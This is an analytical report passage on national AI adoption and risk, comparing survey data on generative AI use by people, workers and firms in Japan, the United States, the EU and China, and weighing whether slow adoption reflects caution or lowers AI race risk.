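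Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, an AI race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little, relative to cutting precautions, in deciding who wins (low μ).

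Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the probability of disaster from about 4.7% to 4.0%.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to knowing nothing, since nobody could tell how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Developers now publish their scores on shared tests, so the bottom row is probably closer to present conditions. These percentages depend on the assumption that the first team to finish gets everything, and are not forecasts. The incentive to skimp on safety would be weaker if several developers could prosper.

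The model includes developers but not users, so it bears on adoption only indirectly. Low demand in one country would matter if it left fewer teams able to afford to race, and the size of that effect is an empirical question. The model also complicates the claim that relocation raises risk. A developer that moves from Tokyo to California leaves the number of teams unchanged. If its engineers instead join a Californian company that is already racing, there is one fewer team, which makes a disaster less likely in most versions of the model. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

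### Ding's theory of national power

Critics of slow adoption can also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that national power comes less from inventing a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry, than from spreading it widely through the economy. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses the cases in Ding's 2024 book. German scientists led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more by applying machine tools and basic chemical processes across many industries. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster and further through the American economy, which Ding sees as the reason the productivity boom of the 1990s happened there.

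In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Ding (2023) distinguished a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations. According to Ding, spreading innovations depends mainly on a broad supply of people with relevant engineering skills, not on a small group of brilliant researchers. On the 2020 Global Innovation Index, China's average rank was 13.8 on measures of innovation and 47.2 on measures of diffusion, while the United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9. These rankings are too old to show how either country is doing with generative AI, but they show that a country can rank much higher on innovation than on diffusion.

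Ding's theory suggests that Singapore, which uses generative AI heavily but has no frontier model, is better placed than a ranking of countries by their models would imply. Japan is weak in both use and model development. But the theory is about technology changing how whole industries work, so depth of adoption tests it better than the share of people who have tried a chatbot.

One reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that a general-purpose technology is hard to identify in advance, and that the benefits take so long to arrive that few politicians will plan for them. Another, David Kang, doubts that the slow spread of computers explains Japan's decline, and points instead to its smaller population and its failure to carry out economic reforms. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, since in the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output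 about 71%. That answers Kang's point about population but not his point about reform.

Parts of the theory also favour the slower adopter. If the benefits take decades to appear, starting a few years late may not matter much. Ding testified that latecomers sometimes spread a technology faster than its pioneers, and cited an estimate that 93% of productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. Importing AI is therefore not a weakness if people know how to use it.

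Losing economic ground also doesn't necessarily mean facing more AI risk. Ding told the senators that the argument had less bearing on other aspects of national security. Economic decline matters for global risk mainly if influence passes to countries with weaker safeguards.

### How officials describe the danger of not using AI

The Japanese government treats the country's low use of AI as a problem rather than as prudence. Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Adopts 1st Basic Plan on AI* (2025) reports that the cabinet adopted the plan on 23 December 2025. In it, the Cabinet Office calls AI a determinant of national power and says Japan cannot afford to fall behind. It complains that people do not actively use AI in daily life or at work, and that even smaller economies have overtaken Japan in developing and investing in it. The goal is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop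 and use AI.

Japanese ministers linked AI to security when they approved the text on 19 December. According to the minutes (Cabinet Office of Japan, *人工知能戦略本部（第３回） 議事概要*, 2025), the communications minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said that Japan needed to develop its own reliable AI to avoid depending too heavily on foreign generative AI. The foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, called AI a diplomatic matter directly tied to national security.

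By mid-2026 the government had drafted a second plan, also titled *人工知能基本計画（案）*, with more emphasis on AI agents. It says that the gap between Japan and growing countries in AI use and private investment widened up to 2025, and that how a society uses agents directly affects its economic, military and technological strength. The draft also calls for active use of highly capable AI to find and fix software flaws, because attackers may use agents to find the same flaws. This is the most convincing version of the claim that not using AI is dangerous, since staying out does not stop the attackers.

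The European Commission has taken a similar position while enforcing the AI Act. In its Apply AI Strategy of October 2025, it encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions, while weighing the risks. In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, Mario Draghi warned that Europe must not remain stuck in the technologies of the previous century as an AI revolution began.

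Officials wrote these documents to promote AI, so they are better evidence of what governments fear than of what would happen. The documents do acknowledge the ordinary risks. Japan's first plan lists false output, crime, privacy violations and excessive reliance on AI, and argues that controlling them is necessary for people to use AI at all.

### What middle powers can do

Japan and most European countries are middle powers in AI. They have enough money and expertise to have some influence, but they can't set the pace of frontier development. Japan's second plan is partly a strategy for that position. The Cabinet Office wants Japan to avoid relying too heavily on any one foreign government or company, for instance by running several models side by side. It also wants other countries to need Japan, whose companies are strong in chipmaking equipment and materials, because it hopes that will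 give Japan bargaining power.

Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI that are not caught up in a rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", developing and sharing safety methods that rivals would keep to themselves. They acknowledge that the states with the most advanced AI are competing with one another, which leaves this role to less capable countries. But developing safety methods is a best-shot problem, so one country's success is enough, and testing a model costs far less than building one. In its first plan, Japan promised to roughly double the staff of its AI Safety Institute immediately, using Britain's institute of more than 200 people as the benchmark.

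Countries could also act jointly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that coalitions often deal with AI risks better than single companies or countries do, and that treating AI as a race between global powers serves no nation's population. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, trust and joint projects lower enmity, which makes every team more careful. A country outside the race could help arrange such projects.

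This requires experts who work with the latest models and a government that other countries take seriously, but it doesn't require a large share of the population to use chatbots. The middle-power argument is therefore mostly against falling behind in expertise, which a country with low everyday use might still avoid.

### The reply from those who favour caution

Supporters of caution can answer that risk seldom moves completely. Carbon emissions usually move only in part, and much AI use is harder to move than steelmaking. Developers' work can move, but a clerk in Osaka who writes a letter without a chatbot does not cause an office in California to send a faulty letter instead.

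Critics may exaggerate how much American regulation would help China. In 2023, Ding told the Senate committee that claims that it would let China race ahead "do not hold water", citing evidence that Chinese language models trailed by years. Those models are now much closer to the frontier, so the claim deserves more attention than it did then, but the narrower gap does not show that regulation would close it.

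A second reply is that other countries can copy restraint, especially when it comes from a large market, as some governments have copied EU rules. Blomquist and colleagues give older examples. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident led to US safety improvements that later contributed to international standards, and rules on aviation and food also began locally. Norms can also spread without a law. AI Impacts, drawing on Barrett, describes how a taboo has helped prevent any use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945, even by nuclear powers fighting countries without them.

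The nuclear example applies less to Japan than to the United States, because the restraint that mattered came from countries with nuclear weapons. National restraint can also be short-lived. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that safety cooperation takes years or decades, while a new government can drop its predecessor's commitments, as happened with the 2023 American order that made developers share safety information.

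Other countries also can't copy a slow adopter's safeguards if it hasn't developed any. Hospitals in Seoul could adopt Japanese rules for checking AI-written medical notes, but they learn nothing from hospitals that simply haven't bought much AI yet.

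## Adoption rates in Japan, the United States, the EU and China

Microsoft estimates that 22.5% of working-age people in Japan used generative AI in early 2026. A Japanese government survey from the same months gives 58.8%, and a government survey of company managers found that 86.4% of firms used it. All three figures could be roughly right, because they measure different groups and different kinds of use. Japan looks either well behind the United States or almost level with it, depending on which figure is used.

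Japan's communications ministry (総務省) made the widest comparison, asking people and managers in Japan, the United States, Germany and China the same questions for its 2026 white paper. *個人におけるAI利用* (2026) gives the results for people, and *企業等におけるAI利用の進展* (2026) gives those for firms. Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026) reports an official count for China by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC). Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys both people and firms, and data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* gives its 2025 results.

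*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports parallel surveys of workers in the United States and six European countries. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan* draws on a large survey by JILPT, a Japanese government institute for labour research. The main source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) analyses.

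| Group and source | What counts as use | Sample and date | Japan | US | EU | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 総務省 | Has ever used a generative AI service | Online panels aged 15–69, 1,236 people in Japan and 624 in each other country, January–February 2026 | 58.8% | 75.6% | Germany 75.6% | 93.6% |
| People, Microsoft | Used a generative AI product during the period | Usage data adjusted to the population aged 15–64, January–March 2026 (China: first half of 2025) | 22.5% | 31.3% | Germany 31.1%, France 47.8% | 15.4% |
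| People, data.europa.eu | Used generative AI tools in the last three months | National surveys, ages 16–74, 2025 | – | – | 32.7% | – |
| People, Xinhua | Generative AI user by CNNIC's count | Share of the whole population, December 2025 | – | – | – | 42.8% |
| Workers, Bick and colleagues | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | About 3,000 people per country who were at work the week before, 19 January–2 February 2026 | – | 43% | 32% (five EU countries and the UK) | – |
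| Workers, OECD | Uses generative AI at work | 22,000 workers, late May–late June 2024 | 6.4% (8.4% for any AI) | – | – | – |
| Firms, 総務省 | Uses generative AI in at least one area of work | Online panels of managers, 515 in Japan and 309 in each other country, January–February 2026 | 86.4% | 90.9% | Germany 91.6% | 98.1% |
| Firms, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Uses any kind of AI in a business function | Firms of all sizes, November 2025–January 2026 | – | 18% (32% weighted by employment) | – | – |
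| Firms, data.europa.eu | Uses at least one of eight AI technologies | 157,000 firms with at least 10 staff, early 2025 | – | – | 20.0% | – |

### People

The ministry asked whether people had ever used a generative AI service, at work or in daily life, so someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and never went back counts as a user. About 65% of Japanese users said they used such a service at least once a week, compared with 76% of users in the United States and Germany and 87% in China. As a share of everyone surveyed, weekly users made up about 38% in Japan, 58% in the United States and Germany, and 81% in China. Japan is still last, and its weekly rate is a third lower than the share of Japanese respondents who had ever used a service.

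Measured adoption rates can vary a lot with the period a survey question covers. Bick and colleagues cite an Italian survey from April 2024 in which 36.7% of people had used AI in the past 12 months and 20.1% in the past month.

The choice of respondents also affects the reported rates. According to the white paper's notes on method, the ministry used online panels, made up of people who have signed up with a survey company to answer questions over the internet. They are probably more comfortable with new software than the average person. The ministry also surveyed equal numbers from each age band, which in Japan meant 206 people per band, although the youngest band (15 to 19) covers five years of age and the others, up to 69, cover ten. This raises the average, since 91.7% of the teenagers had used generative AI and only 33.5% of people in their sixties had. Halving the teenagers' weight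 lowers Japan's rate from 58.8% to about 56%. Japan also has more people in their fifties than in their twenties, so weighting every band by its population would lower the rate further.

Microsoft's estimates draw on records from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology, so they don't depend on who agrees to answer a survey. The ministry's rate is 2.6 times Microsoft's for Japan and 2.4 times for both the United States and Germany. The two methods therefore give different levels of use but similar ratios between the three countries.

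For China, the ministry's rate is six times Microsoft's, probably because Microsoft misses much of the country's use. Its coverage there is patchy, as Our World in Data warns, and Windows records probably capture little of what people do in Chinese phone apps. Microsoft's estimate is from the first half of 2025, but growth since then explains little of the gap. CNNIC's rate rose only from 36.5% in June 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln* (2025), to 42.8% in December. If the ministry's rate for China were about 2.5 times Microsoft's, as it is for the other three countries, Microsoft's estimate would be around 37%.

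CNNIC's 42.8% is also hard to compare with the ministry's 93.6% because it is a share of all 1.4 billion people in China, including small children and the fifth of the population that is offline. The same 602 million users make up 53.5% of China's 1.125 billion internet users. The remaining gap of 40 percentage points is probably due to the enthusiasm of the ministry's panel members, its exclusion of anyone over 69, and its question, which asked whether people had ever used generative AI.

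The official Chinese rate has since risen again. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that it had passed 50% by the end of June 2026. 王 (2026), in *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, makes clear that this is a calculated estimate. CNNIC's rate was 17.6% at the end of 2024, so by this count the rate nearly tripled in 18 months.

Eurostat's EU average of 32.7% covers a wide range. About 48% of people in Denmark had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with fewer than 20% of those aged 25 to 64 in Romania and Italy. For the United States, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 50% of people used it outside work in November 2025. That figure comes from a different survey, taken some months later with a different question, so the gap between 50% and 32.7% probably overstates the American lead.

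### Japan's rise from 2024 to 2026

The ministry's headline rate for Japan more than doubled in a year, from 26.7% to 58.8%. Part of that increase came from adding teenagers to the sample. Among people aged 20 to 69, the group the earlier surveys covered, the rate still almost doubled, to 52.2%. The other countries' rates in the table are also for ages 20 to 69, calculated by averaging the ministry's results for the age bands in that range.

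| Share of people aged 20–69 who had ever used generative AI | January–February 2024 | Fiscal year 2024 (April 2024–March 2025) | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9.1% | 26.7% | 52.2% |
| United States | 46.3% | 68.8% | 74.4% |
| Germany | 34.6% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| China | 56.3% | 81.2% | 93.1% |

Without the teenagers, the United States is about three points ahead of Germany instead of tied with it. With around 520 people in each sample, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

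Japan's gap with the United States grew from 37 to 42 percentage points between the first two surveys, which is consistent with the statement in Japan's second AI plan that the country was falling further behind up to 2025. The gap then shrank to 22 points. Some narrowing was inevitable, because a country where three quarters of people have already tried generative AI has few new users left to gain.

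Microsoft's data also show Japan catching up with the United States, though more slowly. Japan's rate rose by 34% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, which implies a starting point of about 16.8%. It then rose to 24.7% in the second quarter of 2026, the largest proportional rise of any economy that quarter, according to IT之家. The American rate rose from 26.3% in the first half of 2025 to 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, so Japan's rate went from 64% of the American rate to 75%.

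Both sources show growth in Japan, but the ministry's rate roughly doubled in about a year while Microsoft's rose by less than 50%. Perhaps many Japanese people tried a chatbot and then seldom used it, which would raise the share who have ever used one by more than the share who use one in a given quarter. The survey company's panel may also have changed between years.

### Workers

Bick and colleagues found that 43% of workers in the United States used generative AI, compared with 32% across Germany, France, Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and the UK. They asked the same question in every country, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. The European rates ranged from 25.6% in Italy to 36.3% in the UK. The gap had widened since May and June 2025, as the American rate rose by 3.6 points and the rates in Germany, France and Italy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points.

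These surveys also used an online panel, but Bick and colleagues matched it to each country's workforce and weighted the answers to correct for the remaining differences. Their American results for ChatGPT use were close to those of a survey that drew addresses at random and included people without internet access. The researchers consider their rates lower bounds, because people may not notice some of the AI they use, such as Google's summaries above search results.

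Microsoft estimates that 47.8% of working-age people in France used generative AI in early 2026, 1.5 times the share in the United States. But Bick and colleagues found that France had one of the three lowest rates of use at work among the seven countries they studied. They also found less use outside work in France than in the United States, so private use does not explain the difference. Their figure for use at work in France is within four percentage points of Eurostat's, which comes from a separate survey. Microsoft's estimate for France is therefore probably too high, at least relative to its American one, and is weak evidence that the French use more AI than Americans do.

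The most detailed survey of Japanese workers is older. In mid-2024, JILPT questioned 22,000 people, in proportions that matched the national census, and found that 6.4% used generative AI at work. This is not fairly comparable with the American 43%, because American workers answered more than a year and a half later. JILPT also classed workers as non-users of AI if they said that their company did not use it or that they did not know whether it did, so it probably missed people who quietly used ChatGPT at such companies.

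Figures for workers in late 2024 allow a fairer comparison between Japan and the United States. In October and November 2024, the research firm INTAGE surveyed 20,498 Japanese businesspeople, and 11.6% said generative AI had become part of their own work, according to the OECD. Allen's figures imply that about 31% of American workers used it in November 2024. The questions differ, but probably not by enough to explain a nearly threefold gap.

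The OECD also compared JILPT's results with its own early 2022 survey of seven Western countries, including the United States and Germany. On average, 42.4% of finance workers and 29.3% of manufacturing workers in those countries used some kind of AI. The Japanese rates were 17.8% and 8.9% in 2024, more than two years later and after the release of ChatGPT, so Japan was well behind in these industries. Use has grown since then, but the surveys of workers don't show by how much.

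### Firms

The ministry's figure of 86.4% for generative AI adoption in Japanese business comes from an unrepresentative sample. The 515 Japanese managers surveyed all understood their company's overall strategy and worked at firms that had at least 10 staff and had begun to digitalise by 2025. Of these managers, 353 worked at large firms.

The ministry also left out managers who answered "don't know" when asked about their firm's policy on generative AI. They made up 7.4% of the Japanese sample and 0.3% of each other country's sample. Counting them as non-users would lower Japan's rate to about 80% and barely change the American rate, so the gap would grow from 4.5 percentage points to more than 10.

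A year earlier, the ministry had put the Japanese rate at 55.2% and the American one at 90.6%. It is hard to believe that Japanese firms gained 31 points in a year. The ministry also measures the share of Japanese firms with a policy of using generative AI, either actively or in limited areas, and that share rose less, from 49.7% to 68.9%.

Official surveys in the United States give far lower rates. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, with 19.8% using it in early May. Even among firms with at least 250 employees, the rate was 37%. The survey asks about use in the past two weeks and covers firms of every size. Allen notes that about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees.

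Weighting by employment gives large firms more influence on the adoption rate. If nine firms with five workers each don't use AI and a tenth firm with 55 workers does, then 10% of the firms use AI, but 55% of the workers are at a firm that uses it. This weighting raises the Census Bureau's rate from 18% to 32%.

The Census Bureau also changed its question in November 2025. It had asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and an accountant who drafted emails with ChatGPT might well have answered no. The new question covers any business function. Allen reports that the rate under the old wording grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025, which means it rose from about 5.7% to 9.6%. Bick and colleagues report that the first result under the new wording was 17%. A little of that jump was probably real growth, but the new wording seems to have added nearly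 twice as many points as a year of adoption had. In manufacturing, the measured rate rose by 159%.

The new rate may still be too low. If 43% of workers use generative AI for their jobs, at least 43% work for employers where someone uses it, but the Census Bureau's employment-weighted rate is only 32%. The worker survey also covers the public sector, which could account for some of the difference, but some managers probably don't know what their staff use or consider it too minor to report. In the same Census Bureau survey, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds workers using AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, compared with the 18% that reported using AI as a business.

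Eurostat asks about eight technologies, including text mining, image recognition and self-driving machines, and counts a firm as using AI if it uses any of them, so the EU average of 20% covers AI in general. About 9% of firms used AI to generate text, speech or code, and about 10% used it to generate pictures, video or sound. Since some firms did both, the share using generative AI was between 10% and 19%.

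In early 2025, more than 35% of firms in Denmark, Finland and Sweden used at least one of the eight technologies, compared with less than 10% in Romania, Poland, Bulgaria and Greece. The rates have since risen quickly. Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) puts Germany at 37%, up from 26% a year earlier. Finland's rate rose by 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). If firms in the rest of the EU adopted AI at the same proportional pace, the EU average would now be about 28%.

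European firms are ahead of American ones in these headline figures, but behind them when the survey questions are more alike. Bick and colleagues compare the two surveys' most similar questions, about the use of AI to produce goods or services in early 2025, and find that 7% of American firms used it, compared with 4% of EU firms. They estimate that 34% of American firms would have reported using AI if asked Eurostat's broader question.

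Surveys of German firms show how much adoption rates depend on the survey method. For early 2025, Eurostat's rate was 26%, while a survey of senior executives discussed by Bick and colleagues found 65%. In 2026 the official rate was 37%, while the ministry's survey gave 91.6%. If the ministry's method inflated the Japanese rate of 86.4% in the same proportion as the German one, the true rate for Japanese firms with at least 10 staff would be about 35%. The same calculation with the American figures gives about 17%, which is lower partly because the Census Bureau includes very small firms. Neither result is a real estimate, but both suggest that 86.4% is several times too high for ordinary firms.

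China's 98.1% is even less reliable. It comes from a survey of 309 managers, 250 of whom worked at large firms, whereas 99.9% of Chinese enterprises are small or medium-sized, according to Global Times. A representative survey would almost certainly give a much lower rate.

### Depth of adoption

The ministry also asked managers how their firms were organising their use of generative AI, leaving out firms that banned it.

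| Share of managers who reported each approach, January–February 2026 | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change across the whole company | 21.5% | 35.6% | 20.7% | 40.9% |
| Improvements within departments | 32.4% | 40.6% | 48.1% | 32.0% |
| Support for individual productivity only | 11.7% | 22.1% | 26.0% | 23.8% |
| No organised effort | 27.0% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 2.6% |

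Japan differs most in the last row, where more than a quarter of its managers said their firm had no organised effort. Much of the use counted in the 86.4% therefore probably comes from employees acting on their own. But Japan is level with Germany on company-wide change, so either Germany is also a slow adopter by this measure, or managers in the two countries have different ideas of what counts as change.

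The gap is larger in the use of internal data. Only 24.5% of Japanese managers said their firm trained generative AI on company data or had built a database for it to consult, against 57.2% in the United States, 54.4% in Germany and 73.0% in China. Doing either takes more effort than giving staff a chatbot, and it changes a firm more, for example by letting an insurer's system look up old claims.

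Few Japanese firms have rebuilt their work around AI. The ministry asked managers about 14 areas of work, and in each area between 5.6% and 11.9% said their firm had done so. The shares were highest for internal help desks and for writing minutes and emails. About 71% of firms used generative AI for minutes and emails, but in half of those firms individual employees were only using it to speed up their own tasks.

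American firms also tend to use AI narrowly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, of the firms that use it, 57% do so in three or fewer business functions and 66% use it only to help people with tasks. In the EU, The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports on a survey of small and medium-sized firms in which 42% used AI or algorithmic management (software that helps managers assign and monitor work). Most of those users called their use limited and experimental.

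Time spent is the best measure of how deeply workers use generative AI. Bick and colleagues estimate that Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using it in early 2026. This was about twice the share in the UK, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy. The gap between the United States and these countries is much wider in hours than in the number of users, because American users also spend more time with AI.

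Frequent use is also less common in Japan. About 18% of the ministry's Japanese sample used generative AI almost every day, compared with 36% in the United States, 34% in Germany and 40% in China. Japan's rate of near-daily use is half the American rate, although the share of Japanese people who have ever used AI is more than three quarters of the American share. Near-daily use is only slightly higher in China than in the United States, even though far more people in China have tried AI.

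### Which rankings hold

Japan is behind the United States on every measure that covers both countries: the share of people who have ever used generative AI, Microsoft's usage data, use by workers in 2024, adoption by firms, and how deeply firms use AI. The gap in adoption by firms is the least certain. It is 4.5 points, which is about the smallest difference that would be statistically significant with samples of this size, and it depends on how the ministry treats respondents who didn't know.

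Japan's rates are also below Germany's for people, workers and firms, although the two countries are level on company-wide change. It is less clear that Japan trails the EU as a whole, because Germany is the only EU country in the ministry's surveys. Eurostat's figures for Romania and Bulgaria are so low that Japan may well be ahead of some member states.

A larger share of workers use AI at work in the United States than in Europe, and they spend more hours with it. The United States does not clearly lead in use by the general population. The ministry finds it about level with Germany, and Microsoft puts it behind France, Spain, Ireland and the Netherlands. Among firms, the United States is ahead on AI in production but behind on the broader official rates.

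China's position is the most uncertain. It has the highest rates in the ministry's surveys, but Microsoft's estimates for the first half of 2025 put it below both the United States and Japan. The ministry's result is more believable for Chinese people who are online, because Microsoft's coverage of the country is so poor and CNNIC's count is also much higher than Microsoft's. China is therefore probably ahead of Japan. It is harder to tell whether China is also ahead of the United States, because the panels leave out the fifth of Chinese people who are offline.

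## Whether low adoption reflects caution

Slow adoption reflects caution only if people hold back because of the risk. If that were the reason in Japan, we would expect employers to restrict AI on purpose, firms to check its output, and non-users to mention a danger as a reason for not using it. These signs are less common in Japan than in countries that adopted AI faster. The evidence of caution is somewhat stronger in the EU, where many firms that considered AI but decided against it mention the law or data protection.

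### Restrictions and safeguards in firms

Japan's communications ministry asked managers about their firm's policy on generative AI in the same early 2026 survey that produced the 86.4% adoption rate for Japanese firms.

| Firm's policy on generative AI | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use it actively | 30.1% | 34.6% | 40.5% | 49.8% |
| Use it only in certain areas | 38.8% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 45.6% |
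| Ban it | 3.5% | 9.1% | 7.8% | 1.9% |
| No clear policy | 20.2% | 7.8% | 9.7% | 2.3% |
| Manager did not know | 7.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Judged by how many firms ban generative AI or confine it to certain areas, Japanese firms are less cautious than those in the other three countries. About 42% of them set such limits, compared with 57% in the United States, 50% in Germany and 48% in China. Japan also has more firms with no clear policy, which made up a fifth of its whole sample and 31.5% of its small and medium-sized firms. Some of these firms may be waiting deliberately, but the ministry chose managers who understood their company's overall strategy, and they would probably have known about a decision to wait.

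A firm can also be careful by checking what its AI does. The ministry asked firms which measures they took to prevent security, legal or ethical problems and other misuse.

| Measure | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-wide guidelines | 41.1% | 50.4% | 39.6% | 40.3% |
| A department or person responsible for AI governance | 35.9% | 44.9% | 49.6% | 58.4% |
| Expert review before launch | 26.1% | 52.5% | 38.1% | 59.0% |
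| Regular evaluation after launch | 29.1% | 45.7% | 42.2% | 51.9% |
| Stopping the AI provider from training on the firm's inputs | 19.9% | 32.2% | 34.1% | 47.8% |
| Software that detects risks and blocks attacks | 10.4% | 19.9% | 20.7% | 31.4% |
| No measures, or none the manager knew of | 16.3% | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

On average, Japanese firms reported 1.6 of the six safeguards, compared with 2.2 in Germany, 2.5 in the United States and 2.9 in China. Chinese firms also had the highest adoption rate. Four countries are too few to establish a pattern, but if slow adopters were more careful, the order would be reversed.

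The gap in expert review between Japanese and American firms may be wider than the table shows. The percentages match whole numbers of firms only if firms without an organised effort to use generative AI are excluded, so the ministry seems to have put this question only to the rest, which in Japan would be 326 of the 515 firms. If none of the excluded firms had expert review, the rate would fall from 26.1% to 16.5% in Japan, but only from 52.5% to 47% in the United States.

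The ministry's explanation is that firms in the other three countries build generative AI into products and services for customers, as well as using it for minutes and emails, and so are setting up reviews before launch and checks afterwards. This fits part of the table. Japan is level with Germany and China on guidelines, which any office that uses a chatbot needs, but far behind on reviews before launch, which only firms that launch something need. On this reading, Japanese firms have fewer checks in place because they do less with generative AI that requires them.

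The explanation does not work for data protection, because an employee who pastes a client's file into a chatbot can expose that file even if the firm never sells an AI product. When the ministry asked Japanese managers what worried them, 46.4% chose leaks of internal information, the highest share in the four countries. Yet their firms were the least likely to stop AI providers from training on what staff type in.

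All of these figures come from managers describing their own firms. A manager can count a colleague's quick look at a slide as an expert review, and the survey doesn't show whether a review ever stopped a bad product. The last row also combines managers whose firms do nothing with managers who don't know what their firms do. Japanese managers may also tend to select fewer answers. They chose 1.8 worries on average, compared with 2.1 for the Americans, but that difference is much smaller than the one in safeguards, so this tendency probably explains only part of the safeguards gap.

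### Why people do not use it

In Japan, few people who had never used a generative AI tool for text gave a reason that sounds like caution. The table shows the main answers from the survey of individuals by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), which allowed more than one answer.

| Reason for not using text tools | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
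| No need for it in life or work | 42.4% | 47.7% | 50.9% | 24.7% |
| Don't know how to use it | 38.8% | 18.5% | 16.5% | 32.9% |
| No attractive service | 12.9% | 10.6% | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Worried about leaks, security or safety | 10.4% | 19.9% | 16.0% | 20.5% |
| Worried about quality | 6.5% | 13.4% | 14.2% | 26.0% |

Japanese non-users were the least likely to mention security or quality and the most likely to say they did not know how to use the tools. The Chinese column covers only about 73 people, because nearly everyone else in that sample had used a text tool.

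Japan has more non-users, so the figures here are shares of everyone surveyed. Security was at least part of the reason that 4.7% of the Japanese sample and 6.9% of the American sample avoided text tools. In Japan, 17.5% did not use the tools and did not know how, compared with 6.4% in the United States. That 11-point difference is about as large as the whole gap in non-use, 45.0% against 34.6%, so not knowing how is common enough to account for the gap, while security concerns are not. Teaching everyone to use a chatbot would not necessarily close it, though, since some of these people also saw no need for one.

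Some people who answer "no need" may distrust the technology and not want to explain why. About 75% of Japanese respondents considered it a risk that people will mistake realistic fake videos, voices or images for real ones. But concern about every risk that the ministry had also asked about a year earlier rose while use roughly doubled. Many people evidently worry about AI and use it anyway.

The best evidence of caution among individuals comes from a question about using AI for specific purposes, such as translation or planning. Depending on the purpose, 16–28% of Japanese respondents said they would consider using it under certain conditions. Some may be waiting for better safeguards, though others may want a lower price or a simpler product. Fewer respondents (10–17%) refused outright, and the ministry found that this share was not much higher than in the other three countries.

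### Why firms hold back

Japanese firms also report a shortage of skills more often than a fear of harm. JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that promotes the digital economy, surveyed 1,107 firms with at least 50 employees for *企業IT利活用動向調査2026* (2026). The survey records the obstacles that firms using AI met before and after they introduced it.

| Obstacle | Before introducing AI | After introducing AI |
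|---|---|---|
| Too few people able to develop or run AI | 47.6% | 31.1% |
| Staff lack training or understanding | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Unclear purpose or measures of success | 43.1% | 20.1% |
| Security worries | 35.1% | 32.3% |
| Privacy worries | 31.6% | 27.1% |
| Doubts about the reliability of results | 28.6% | 27.1% |

Security was a real concern for about a third of these firms, so caution plays some part. But the answers come from firms that went ahead, and those that stayed out may have had other reasons. The change over time is more informative. Confusion about the purpose of AI fell by half once firms had some experience, while worries about security, privacy and reliability hardly changed. A firm that waits because it doesn't know what AI is for could resolve that by trying it, but it would still face the security, privacy and reliability risks.

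In the same survey, 22.4% of firms were running trials of AI in particular tasks, which may well be a careful way to begin. A larger group, 37.7%, had no concrete activity and were still discussing AI or planning to discuss it.

For the EU, the answers point more towards caution. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), gives Eurostat's 2025 results for firms with at least ten staff that had considered using AI. Of these firms, 70.31% gave a lack of expertise as a reason for not using it, 53.61% cited unclear legal consequences, and only 17.79% thought AI was not useful to them. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) also lists data protection concerns among the main barriers.

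A firm that avoids generative AI because it can't tell what the law allows is being cautious, but mostly about its own risk of a fine or lawsuit. As a result, it may avoid the wrong uses. A furniture maker might give up a harmless tool for writing product descriptions because its lawyer is unsure about the rules, while a bolder competitor uses AI to sort job applications.

The 53.61% is also a share of a fairly small group. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute) breaks down the same Eurostat survey by firm size, and its percentages appear to cover all firms of each size, including those that use AI.

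| Reason for not using AI | Firms with 50–249 staff | Firms with 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.51% | 10.32% |
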